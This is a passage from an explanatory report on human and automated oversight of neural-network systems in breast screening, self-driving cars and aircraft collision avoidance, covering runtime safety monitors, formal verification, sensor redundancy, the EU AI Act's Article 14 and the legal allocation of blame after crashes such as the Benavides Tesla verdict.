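The last of these is the most serious. The London researchers could see within weeks that the AI was recalling too many women, partly because they had human readers to compare it with. If a new X-ray machine instead made the AI miss too many cancers, and nobody read the mammograms it cleared, the errors would be discovered only when the cancers were diagnosed between screenings or at the next one, up to three years later.

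Having people read a random sample of the mammograms the AI clears would be a weak check on whether it has got worse. In PRAIM, radiologists found a cancer in about one in 5,800 mammograms that the AI had tagged as normal. Checking 10,000 of these would turn up about two cancers on average, or three or four if the AI had become twice as likely to miss one, and chance could easily produce that difference. A screening programme would do better to run the AI regularly on a fixed set of mammograms with known cancers, add images from each new machine, and, whenever a machine's software changes, stop automatic clearing until the programme has repeated the test.

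It therefore makes sense to remove the second reader from low-risk mammograms first, which MASAI supports, and to remove the last reader only after a trial has tested that step. England began a much larger trial of AI in breast screening in November 2026. It will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). With that many women, researchers can measure errors that occur only once in several thousand mammograms, as long as they follow the women until interval cancers have had time to appear. The Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* but warns that it will not remove the immediate need for more radiologists.

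## Limits on the system when no person can act in time

A car about to hit something can't wait for a person to intervene, whereas a breast-screening programme can wait days for a second opinion. *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes* (Manheim, 2018) describes the dilemma this creates. People need to be involved because neural networks can fail on adversarial examples and don't detect when their context has changed. But companies use these networks largely because they are faster and cheaper than people, so making every decision wait for a person removes much of the reason for using them.

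Designers can restrict what the network can do instead of checking each decision. The strictest method confines the network to an envelope of actions, with a mathematical proof that none of them leads to a collision. The proof requires an exact description of how the system and its surroundings behave. Stock exchanges use a cruder limit, a "circuit breaker" that restricts how far a price can move, whatever the cause. It is easy to build but guarantees much less. Manheim proposes a compromise, the dynamic safety envelope, whose limits people adjust as conditions change. Waymo's good crash record suggests that cars can handle most emergencies without a person, but it does not show which safeguards are responsible.

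### A simpler controller in reserve

The Simplex architecture combines a controller that performs well but can't be verified, such as a neural network, with a simpler one that engineers have verified. A decision module monitors the state of the system and the network's proposed actions. As *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes, the module switches to the simpler controller if those actions could become unsafe, and switches back once the system is safe and stable. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. The backup doesn't have to perform as well as the network because it only has to maintain or restore safety, an asymmetry that *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls fundamental.

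Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second towards a stationary lorry, and the decision module checks the situation ten times a second. It allows for the network accelerating the car at 3 metres per second squared until the next check. The car would then cover 3 metres, reach 30.3 metres per second and need another 76.5 metres to stop, braking at 6 metres per second squared. The module can therefore leave the network in control until the lorry is about 80 metres away. A driver who takes 2.5 seconds to respond would have to notice the lorry from at least 150 metres away.

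On a real road, the module has to account for many possible movements. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, it calculates every position the car could reach in the near future and switches to the backup if any of them overlaps with an obstacle or a position another vehicle could reach. The main difficulty is designing the switching rule, because the car brakes unnecessarily if the module switches too early, and even the backup cannot prevent a crash if the module switches too late.

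The unverified controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, a backup for the pilot that stops aircraft from flying into the ground by rolling them level and pulling up.

Later versions relax the original requirements. In the traditional design, the backup stays in control permanently after a switch. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) adds a way to return control to the network and to retrain it after a mistake. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that checks during operation can replace verifying the backup in advance, so the backup can be a neural network too. In one of its case studies, groups of F-16 aircraft provably avoided collisions even though the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands.

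All these guarantees depend on the decision module having correct information about where things are. The 80-metre calculation starts from the distance to the lorry, so if the car's perception has missed the lorry, nothing triggers the module to switch. According to *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), designers of traditional safety monitors often take such information for granted. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) makes the same point about lane-keeping, where a controller that is safe with perfect perception can still let the car leave its lane in fog if a network misjudges where the lane is.

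### A minimum distance with a proof

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presents Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that a car can follow whatever software plans its route. The researchers developed RSS at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, because they thought test driving could never provide enough evidence of safety. A system that causes one fatal accident per million hours has a 37% chance of completing a million hours without any. They wanted no more than one per billion hours. Testing for that would take about 30 billion miles, and the testing would have to restart after every change to the planning software.

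The best-known rule sets the minimum distance to the car in front:

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / 2b − v₂² / 2B

Here v₁ is the speed of the rear car and v₂ is the speed of the front car. During its response time ρ, the rear car might still accelerate at up to a. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most B. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

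Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, with a response time ρ of 0.5 seconds and with a = 2, b = 6 and B = 8 metres per second squared. The minimum distance is 15 + 0.25 + 80.08 − 56.25, or about 39 metres. With a response time of 2.5 seconds, it would be about 127 metres.

If the distance falls below the minimum, the rear car must begin braking within its response time and continue until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. The proof that it never hits the front car assumes that the cars start at a safe distance. When the distance becomes unsafe, the minimum has left the rear car just enough room to stop, so the cars can't collide before the distance is safe again. The same argument applies each time the distance becomes unsafe. With several vehicles nearby, the car calculates a limit for each and obeys the strictest. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) built formal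 models of the distance rules and proved safety theorems for cars travelling in the same direction and towards each other.

RSS guarantees that a car will not cause an accident if the assumptions hold, but a car surrounded by others cannot stop them from hitting it. If the front car in the example brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, the rear car needs about 50 metres, so 39 is too few. Assuming that the front car could stop instantly would cover every case, but it would require 95 metres and disrupt normal traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the assumed values.

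They also let a car assume that a pedestrian hidden behind a parked vehicle will not suddenly step into its path, because otherwise the car could hardly drive past a parked bus. The girl in Santa Monica did something very similar when she crossed between two stationary vehicles. The car has to respond once a pedestrian becomes visible, but the proof no longer rules out a collision.

A more basic problem is that the network may not detect a pedestrian at all. The car can calculate a safe distance only to objects it has detected, so it can obey every rule and still hit the pedestrian.

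### Proving what a network will do

Formal verification means trying to prove that a network's output satisfies a rule for every input in a given range. In the four-pixel stop-sign classifier from earlier, the score was 0.5, and changing every pixel by one brightness step could lower it by at most 0.04. The score therefore stays above zero for every combination of changes of up to 12 steps per pixel, and nobody has to test the combinations one by one.

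Proving limits on a deep network's output is harder because of the function that turns negative values into zero. Suppose a network's input x lies between −1 and 1. One unit outputs x if it is positive and zero otherwise, another does the same with −x, and the network adds the two results. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so adding the two upper limits shows only that the sum is at most 2. To prove that the sum never exceeds 1.5, a program has to consider two cases. If x is positive, the second unit outputs zero, and if x is negative, the first does, so the sum is never more than 1.

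With 300 such units there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method that splits the problem into cases only when necessary. Splitting on about a tenth of the units often settled the state of all the others. The paper also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

"Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks" tests its method on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that issues turning advice to unmanned aircraft to prevent collisions. The original design looked up the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, too large for many aircraft computers. Engineers replaced the table with 45 small networks that together need less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 units and uses the distance, directions and speeds of the two aircraft to choose between "clear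 of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side.

Katz and colleagues proved that 42 of the networks never output "clear of conflict" in defined situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. Checking another property took their program more than four days of computing for 41 networks, and it ran out of time on four more. The program also found an input for which one network's advice contradicted the table, and the engineers planned to correct this error by retraining. The developers had earlier tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulations cannot rule out an error between the tested points.

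Verification has since become much faster. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three programs settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions with a limit of about two minutes per question. The table shows results for the overall winner. The program refutes a question by finding an input that breaks the rule.

| Networks | Adjustable numbers in each | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
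|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's size is not the only obstacle to checking it. The program answered every question about a network with 138 million adjustable numbers. It left more than a third of the questions unanswered for transformers, which have fewer than 80,000 adjustable numbers but use more complicated calculations. The difficulty also depends on how large a range of inputs a question covers. For the image networks, the questions concern slight changes to particular pictures. The program could not prove any traffic sign safe from the changes tested, and it found a successful attack in 36 of 45 cases.

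Verification programs can also be wrong. In the main part of the competition, the winner gave one incorrect answer and another program gave 94. The runner-up gave none, although two researchers had built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. The organisers want every program to eventually supply a proof that others can check.

Even a correct safety proof may cover too little. A network can give sensible advice in each situation that engineers examined and still make two aircraft collide after a series of turns. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, modelled how the aircraft move after each piece of advice and found cases in which they collided. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) likewise argues that a safety proof has to include this movement.

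The proofs also assume that the network's inputs are correct. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) notes that ACAS Xu calculates them from transponder signals and sensors such as radar and cameras. If the radar reports the wrong distance, the network may give the advice that engineers verified for that distance rather than for the actual one.

Camera-based systems are also hard to specify, a problem that *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) lists among the main challenges of certification under the name "specifiability". An engineer can express "an aircraft directly ahead" as a range of distances and angles, but nobody can write down which combinations of pixels show a pedestrian. Verification can prove that a network's answer stays the same when a particular photograph changes slightly, but not that the network recognises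 every pedestrian, because nobody can state that rule exactly enough to prove it.

### Restricting the system and stopping it

A company can also keep its network out of situations that the network handles badly. A Level 4 car drives only within set limits, for example on streets, speeds and weather, and stops in a minimal risk condition when it can't continue. This works only if the car detects that it has reached a limit.

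A car can enforce limits on where and when it drives without using its image network, by checking its position against a map and the time against a clock. A ban on driving in fog is harder to enforce because the car has to detect the fog, and its cameras may miss it for the same reason they miss a pedestrian. Maps can also be out of date. The Waymo cars that entered a construction closure near Burlingame were on a freeway where they were normally allowed to drive.

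A lower speed limit helps even if perception fails completely. A car travelling at 30 kilometres an hour has about a third of the kinetic energy it has at 50, so it does less damage to a pedestrian it never detected. The disadvantage is that the car also drives slowly on the many journeys when nothing goes wrong.

Stopping also has risks, and a minimal risk condition is only the least dangerous state the car can reach. If a driverless car stops in a motorway lane, another vehicle could hit it, much as the Ford hit a stopped car in San Antonio. Cars that stop on city streets can block traffic, as Waymo's did during the San Francisco power cut. A company therefore has to plan where its cars can stop and how quickly somebody can move them, especially if one fault could stop a thousand at once.

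### Independent sensors

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that their distance rule depends on perception. They propose three separate perception systems based on different technologies, such as cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The car treats a situation as dangerous if at least two of the three systems do.

Suppose each system misses a danger with probability p in an hour, and also reports a false danger with probability p. Let c be the factor by which two systems fail together more often than they would by chance. The car goes wrong only if at least two systems make the same kind of error, and there are three possible pairs and two kinds of error. The probability that it goes wrong is therefore at most

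6cp²

If each system fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are unrelated (c = 1), the car goes wrong at most about six times in ten billion hours. The company can then test each system for roughly 100,000 hours instead of testing the whole car for a billion hours.

The weak point is c, because the argument avoids an impossible amount of testing by making an assumption about c that is just as hard to test. Suppose two systems fail together 100 times as often as chance would predict. That would still happen only about once in 100 million hours, so a 100,000-hour test would almost certainly not reveal it. Yet the upper limit on the car's error rate would be 100 times higher, and well above the target.

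There are good physical reasons to expect a low c for some pairs of sensors. Radar works well in bad weather but can react to irrelevant metal objects, which rarely confuse a camera. In fog, a camera tends to miss objects, while lidar may report false ones because its light reflects off droplets. Image networks share errors, which suggests that two neural networks using the same camera are much less independent. A car that relies on cameras alone therefore lacks most of the protection that different sensors provide.

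Under the voting rule, if only the lidar detects a pedestrian, the other two systems outvote it and the car drives on. Braking whenever any one system reports a danger would avoid this, but the car would also brake for every system's false alarms. With the numbers above, that could mean about three needless emergency stops in 100,000 hours, instead of about three in ten billion. Uber delayed braking in its test cars because of such false alarms.

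Another form of redundancy is a backup that does a simpler task than the network. To brake, a car only needs to detect that something solid is in its way, not whether it is a pedestrian or a bicycle. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) pairs a learned perception system with a safety layer that engineers can verify, so that the car can tolerate the network's faults while driving. In Tempe, Uber had switched off a backup of this kind, the Volvo's own emergency braking.

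Developers can also add a monitor that checks whether perception is currently reliable. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) points out that such a monitor should make the system safer without making it less available. This involves the same trade-off as deferral, between missed errors and needless interruptions.

### What people can do more slowly

People still have to choose the limits, but they don't have to do it within seconds. In Manheim's dynamic safety envelope, software detects unusual changes and people decide whether to adjust the limits. His example is a program that bans accounts for spreading automated propaganda. An attacker could feed it misleading examples until it bans the wrong accounts. If a statistical test detects a sudden change in the messages, the program can stop, or exclude the new messages from its training, until someone reviews them.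 For cars, people might increase the minimum following distance in a region where it has begun to snow.

Manheim suggests that a regulator or an industry body could set the limits instead of the company that runs the system. In 2018 he knew of no existing system of this kind, and he called his proposal a stopgap that would make AI safer but not fully safe.

This work differs from real-time supervision in what it asks of people.

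| | Real-time supervision | Slower oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | Seconds | Hours to months |
| Evidence | One situation as it unfolds | Records from many vehicles or patients |
| Main difficulty | Staying alert for a rare error | Getting complete records and interpreting them |
| What it can prevent | The accident about to happen | Similar accidents later |

A driver may never experience a fault that occurs once in a million miles, but a fleet that covers a million miles a day will encounter it about once a day. Suppose a fleet normally brakes sharply 100 times a day, with random variation of about 10 either way. If a software update raises the average to 150, the change is obvious the next day. If it raises the average to only 105, the company needs about five weeks of data before the increase is three times the random variation in the average, and the cars keep driving with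 the fault during that time.

Drift is also hardest to detect in misses because, as in breast screening, they are the hardest errors to count. A car company can automatically count sharp braking, but not the pedestrians its cars failed to detect and happened not to hit. To find those, it has to compare recordings with data from a separate sensor or have people label a sample.

Reviewing incidents requires good records and someone to look at them. The Ford in San Antonio did not keep good records, and Uber rarely looked at its records. Reviewers also need time and technical skill, and they too can become careless. But unlike a driver with two seconds left to act, they can take breaks, consult colleagues and repeat an analysis.

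The reviewers also need the authority to restrict or withdraw a system, and they must use that authority before the fault causes much more harm. California took six days after the incident near Burlingame to bar Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, whereas NHTSA had still not decided on a recall 22 months into its investigation of Tesla's detection of poor visibility.

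## Legal duties of oversight and who is blamed when it fails

Lawmakers can require a person to oversee a system from the start, and can decide before any accident who is responsible if the oversight fails. They may want that person to prevent harm or to answer for it afterwards, and an arrangement can give them someone who answers for harm without preventing it.

Suppose a neural network writes reports on chest scans, and a hospital requires a doctor to sign each report after reading only the text. The doctor can't catch a missed tumour, because the text gives no sign of it. But if a patient sues, the hospital can name a professional who approved the report. By contrast, automatic emergency braking prevents collisions although nobody oversees it while it works.

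### What Article 14 asks for

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes many medical devices. Under Article 14 of the Act, the provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight should reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that those other requirements include accuracy and robustness. A provider therefore can't use human oversight to excuse an unstable network.

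The article lists five things the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table compares them with the five conditions for human backup.

| The overseer must be able to | Condition it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | 1, seeing the error | Whether the person has any information that does not come from the network |
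| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | 3, attention and skill | Boredom, rare errors and loss of skill |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | 1, seeing the error | Whether a correctly understood output is true |
| (d) Disregard, override or reverse the output | 5, doing more good than harm | How often the person overrides outputs that were right |
| (e) Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | 4, time to act | Whether the person has time to press the button |

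None of the five addresses condition 2, that the person does not fail on the same cases as the network. The article's closest rule covers systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. It requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. There is no such rule for medical devices.

Item (b) is also a weak protection, because a person can know about automation bias and still follow a wrong suggestion. Mitchell and colleagues criticize such rules more broadly for listing what overseers must be able to do while barely addressing whether people can realistically do it at each decision.

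The word "effectively" could fill some of these gaps. A strict court might decide that a system with a stop button still fails the requirement if its overseer has only half a second to react. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, expect that courts will have to settle what the word means. European standards bodies are writing technical standards for the Act, but a company that follows them is only presumed to have complied.

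The organisation that uses the system has duties too. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must suspend the system if it has reason to think that use as instructed creates a risk of harm. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months. Six months would be far too short for breast screening, because a missed cancer can go unnoticed for years.

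### When the duty applies

No company has to comply with Article 14 yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms the new dates.

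| Type of system | When Article 14 applies |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in medical devices, lifts, toys and some other regulated products | From 2 August 2028 |
| Cars, aircraft and trains | Not directly |
| Machinery | Not directly, but equivalent requirements are due by 2 August 2028 |

Cars are in the third row because *Annex I* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists the law on approving new vehicles in Section B, to which most of the Act does not apply. According to *Recital 49* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the Commission must instead take the Act's requirements into account when it adopts further rules for cars. Article 14 therefore does not directly protect the driver of a Level 2 car, for whom the argument for human backup is especially weak.

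Many medical systems also won't have to comply for years. A company that sells the first unit of a scan-reading system in July 2028 can keep selling the system in 2031 without complying, unless it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The Commission can also limit how Article 14 applies to medical devices if the law on those devices already provides equal protection.

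The Omnibus also weakened a related duty. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The separate duty to choose trained overseers remains.

A company can't avoid the rules for high-risk systems by adding a human overseer. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system counts as high-risk.

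### Green's objection

Laws like this may do harm if they require oversight that people cannot perform. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, proposals, guidelines and other documents from around the world. He found that they rarely cited evidence that oversight works, and that those that did usually expressed doubts about it. He concluded from research on how people use algorithms that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require.

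He argues that this makes the policies worse than useless, because they make flawed systems look acceptable. If an agency may use an algorithm as long as a person makes the final decision, it has less reason to check whether the algorithm works well. When something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the employee who approved the output.

Green proposes a remedy with two stages. Before using an algorithm for an important decision, an agency would have to justify the choice in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The public would then be able to review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. These rules would exclude an algorithm that is untrustworthy or badly suited to the task, even with a person in charge. A hospital that adopted the first stage would have to measure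 its doctors' miss rate and false override rate with the system before relying on their oversight.

Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence on human oversight is mixed. In some studies, people did catch automated systems' errors, so the useful question is when they can. The good results of the Swedish screening trial support this view.

Green also limits "human oversight" to a person's judgment at the moment the algorithm gives its output. Gaube and colleagues include slower work, such as a hospital compliance officer using patients' reports to require that a system be retrained. They agree with Green that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control. Some of the disagreement is therefore about the definition of oversight.

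A more practical objection is that testing takes time. If a hospital waits two years for a trial of a system that would have found more cancers, some patients will be worse off. The hospital would also have to decide which software updates require a new test. These problems are a reason to match the amount of evidence to the danger and accept smaller studies where a mistake is easy to reverse, but they don't justify relying on untested oversight when an error can kill someone.

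So Green's claim about what people can do is too general, but his proposal doesn't depend on it. If oversight works for a particular task, a company should be able to show that it does.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how the person nearest to an automated system can take the blame when it fails, despite having had little control over it. She named this pattern after the part of a car that is built to collapse in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the person protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

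The crash in Tempe partly fits this description. Only the test driver was convicted of a crime, although the NTSB held Uber's safety management partly responsible. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable for Elaine Herzberg's death. Uber settled with her family. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was not simply a scapegoat, since the NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash.

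Sterz and colleagues offer a way to judge whether such blame is fair. They hold that an overseer is effective only if four conditions are met:

- Causal power: the person can change what the system does or what results from it. A stop button that doesn't work gives no causal power, and neither does an override that is available for only a fraction of a second.
- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation to recognise the risk and choose a suitable action.
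- Self-control: the person can decide on an action and carry it out. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind is bound to wander.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk. An employee who has to file a report after every override may prefer to let a doubtful output pass.

On this account, a person is morally responsible for preventing the harm if and only if they meet the first three conditions. The overseer of the dull fleet is therefore neither effective nor to blame. More than one party can meet the conditions, so Uber's managers, who knew the test car's design and could have changed it, can share responsibility with the driver. Sterz and colleagues caution that legal responsibility may follow different rules.

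Their conditions are close to conditions 1, 3 and 4 of the argument for human backup, but add intentions. They matter for lawmakers because they link the two reasons for requiring a person. An overseer who can't prevent the harm can't fairly be made to answer for it either. The doctor who signs reports without seeing the scans has the formal power to refuse but doesn't know enough to use it.

### The Benavides verdict

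American courts usually divide responsibility after a crash. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone, bent down to look for it, and drove through a junction at about 100 kilometres an hour. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the car hit a parked SUV that Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside. Benavides Leon died and Angulo was severely injured.

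Tesla blamed the driver, McGee, who had overridden the car's speed control by pressing the accelerator. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had exaggerated what it could do. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. It set compensatory damages at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla.

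Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July, several groups filed arguments supporting the company. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla's conduct was not bad enough to deserve punishment, and stresses that the jury held the driver mainly responsible. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the appeal court to throw out the verdict or, failing that, limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. If that means three times Tesla's share of the compensation, the limit would be about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which also supports Tesla, listed the appeal as pending.

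The jury's division of blame fits Sterz and colleagues' account. McGee could have watched the road, and Tesla could have changed where Autopilot worked and how it checked on drivers. The jury rejected the idea that a driver's duty to supervise always relieves the manufacturer of responsibility. But this is one jury's decision about a 2019 car, and the appeal court may still reverse it.

### The British alternative

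Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns much of the responsibility before any crash happens. To count as self-driving, a car must be able to drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it in order to step in immediately. For each authorised car, a company known as the authorised self-driving entity takes responsibility for how the car drives itself. The person in the driving seat, called the user-in-charge, generally can't be prosecuted for how the car drives while it is driving itself, for example if it speeds or runs a red light, but remains responsible for other matters, such as insurance.

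The car may signal for the user-in-charge to take over, and that person becomes responsible for the driving again once the time allowed has passed. To get authorisation, the company must therefore show that the signal leaves enough time to prepare, and that the car can handle the situation safely if nobody responds. Under an earlier law, from 2018, the car's insurer compensates victims of a crash that the car causes while driving itself, so an injured pedestrian doesn't first have to prove what was wrong with the network. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

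A Level 2 car does not qualify because its driver has to monitor it, so the driver remains legally responsible. The scheme is also untested. In 2025 the government planned to fully implement it in the second half of 2027.

### What each rule encourages manufacturers to build

Article 14 encourages companies to build safeguards that are easy to show an inspector, such as a stop button, a training module on automation bias, or a screen that explains the output. An independent source of information or more time to react may protect people better, but these cost more and the article does not explicitly require them. Courts could change this by requiring evidence that people catch errors.

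When a court divides fault, the manufacturer's incentive to prevent crashes depends on its share. Suppose better driver monitoring for a fleet would cost $50 million and prevent crashes that do $90 million of harm. A manufacturer that expects to pay for a third of the harm would save only $30 million, which is less than the monitoring costs. If it had to pay for all the harm, it would save $90 million and install the monitoring.

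Punitive damages can make up the difference, and in the Benavides case they raised what Tesla owed to nearly twice the total harm. But they are hard to predict, and most crashes never reach a jury. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also objects to any legal duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. This is understandable, because almost any missing feature can look like a defect after a crash. But if the court agreed, a manufacturer would have less reason to be the first to install a better monitor, such as one that would have noticed the distracted BlueCruise drivers.

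Holding drivers partly to blame gives them a reason to pay attention, but it does little to prevent the errors they make while trying to supervise. For example, the test-track drivers who watched an obstacle until they hit it already had a strong reason to brake.

The British rule gives the company a strong reason to build a car that doesn't need a human backup, and to keep it off roads it can't handle. It also gives the company a reason to avoid that responsibility by selling a very capable system as driver assistance. The driver would then have little to do for hours but still be responsible for what the car did. The Act partly counters this by making it an offence to market an unauthorised car in a way that could make people think it drives itself. That may stop a company from exaggerating, but drivers can also learn to trust a Level 2 car too much simply because it hardly ever fails.
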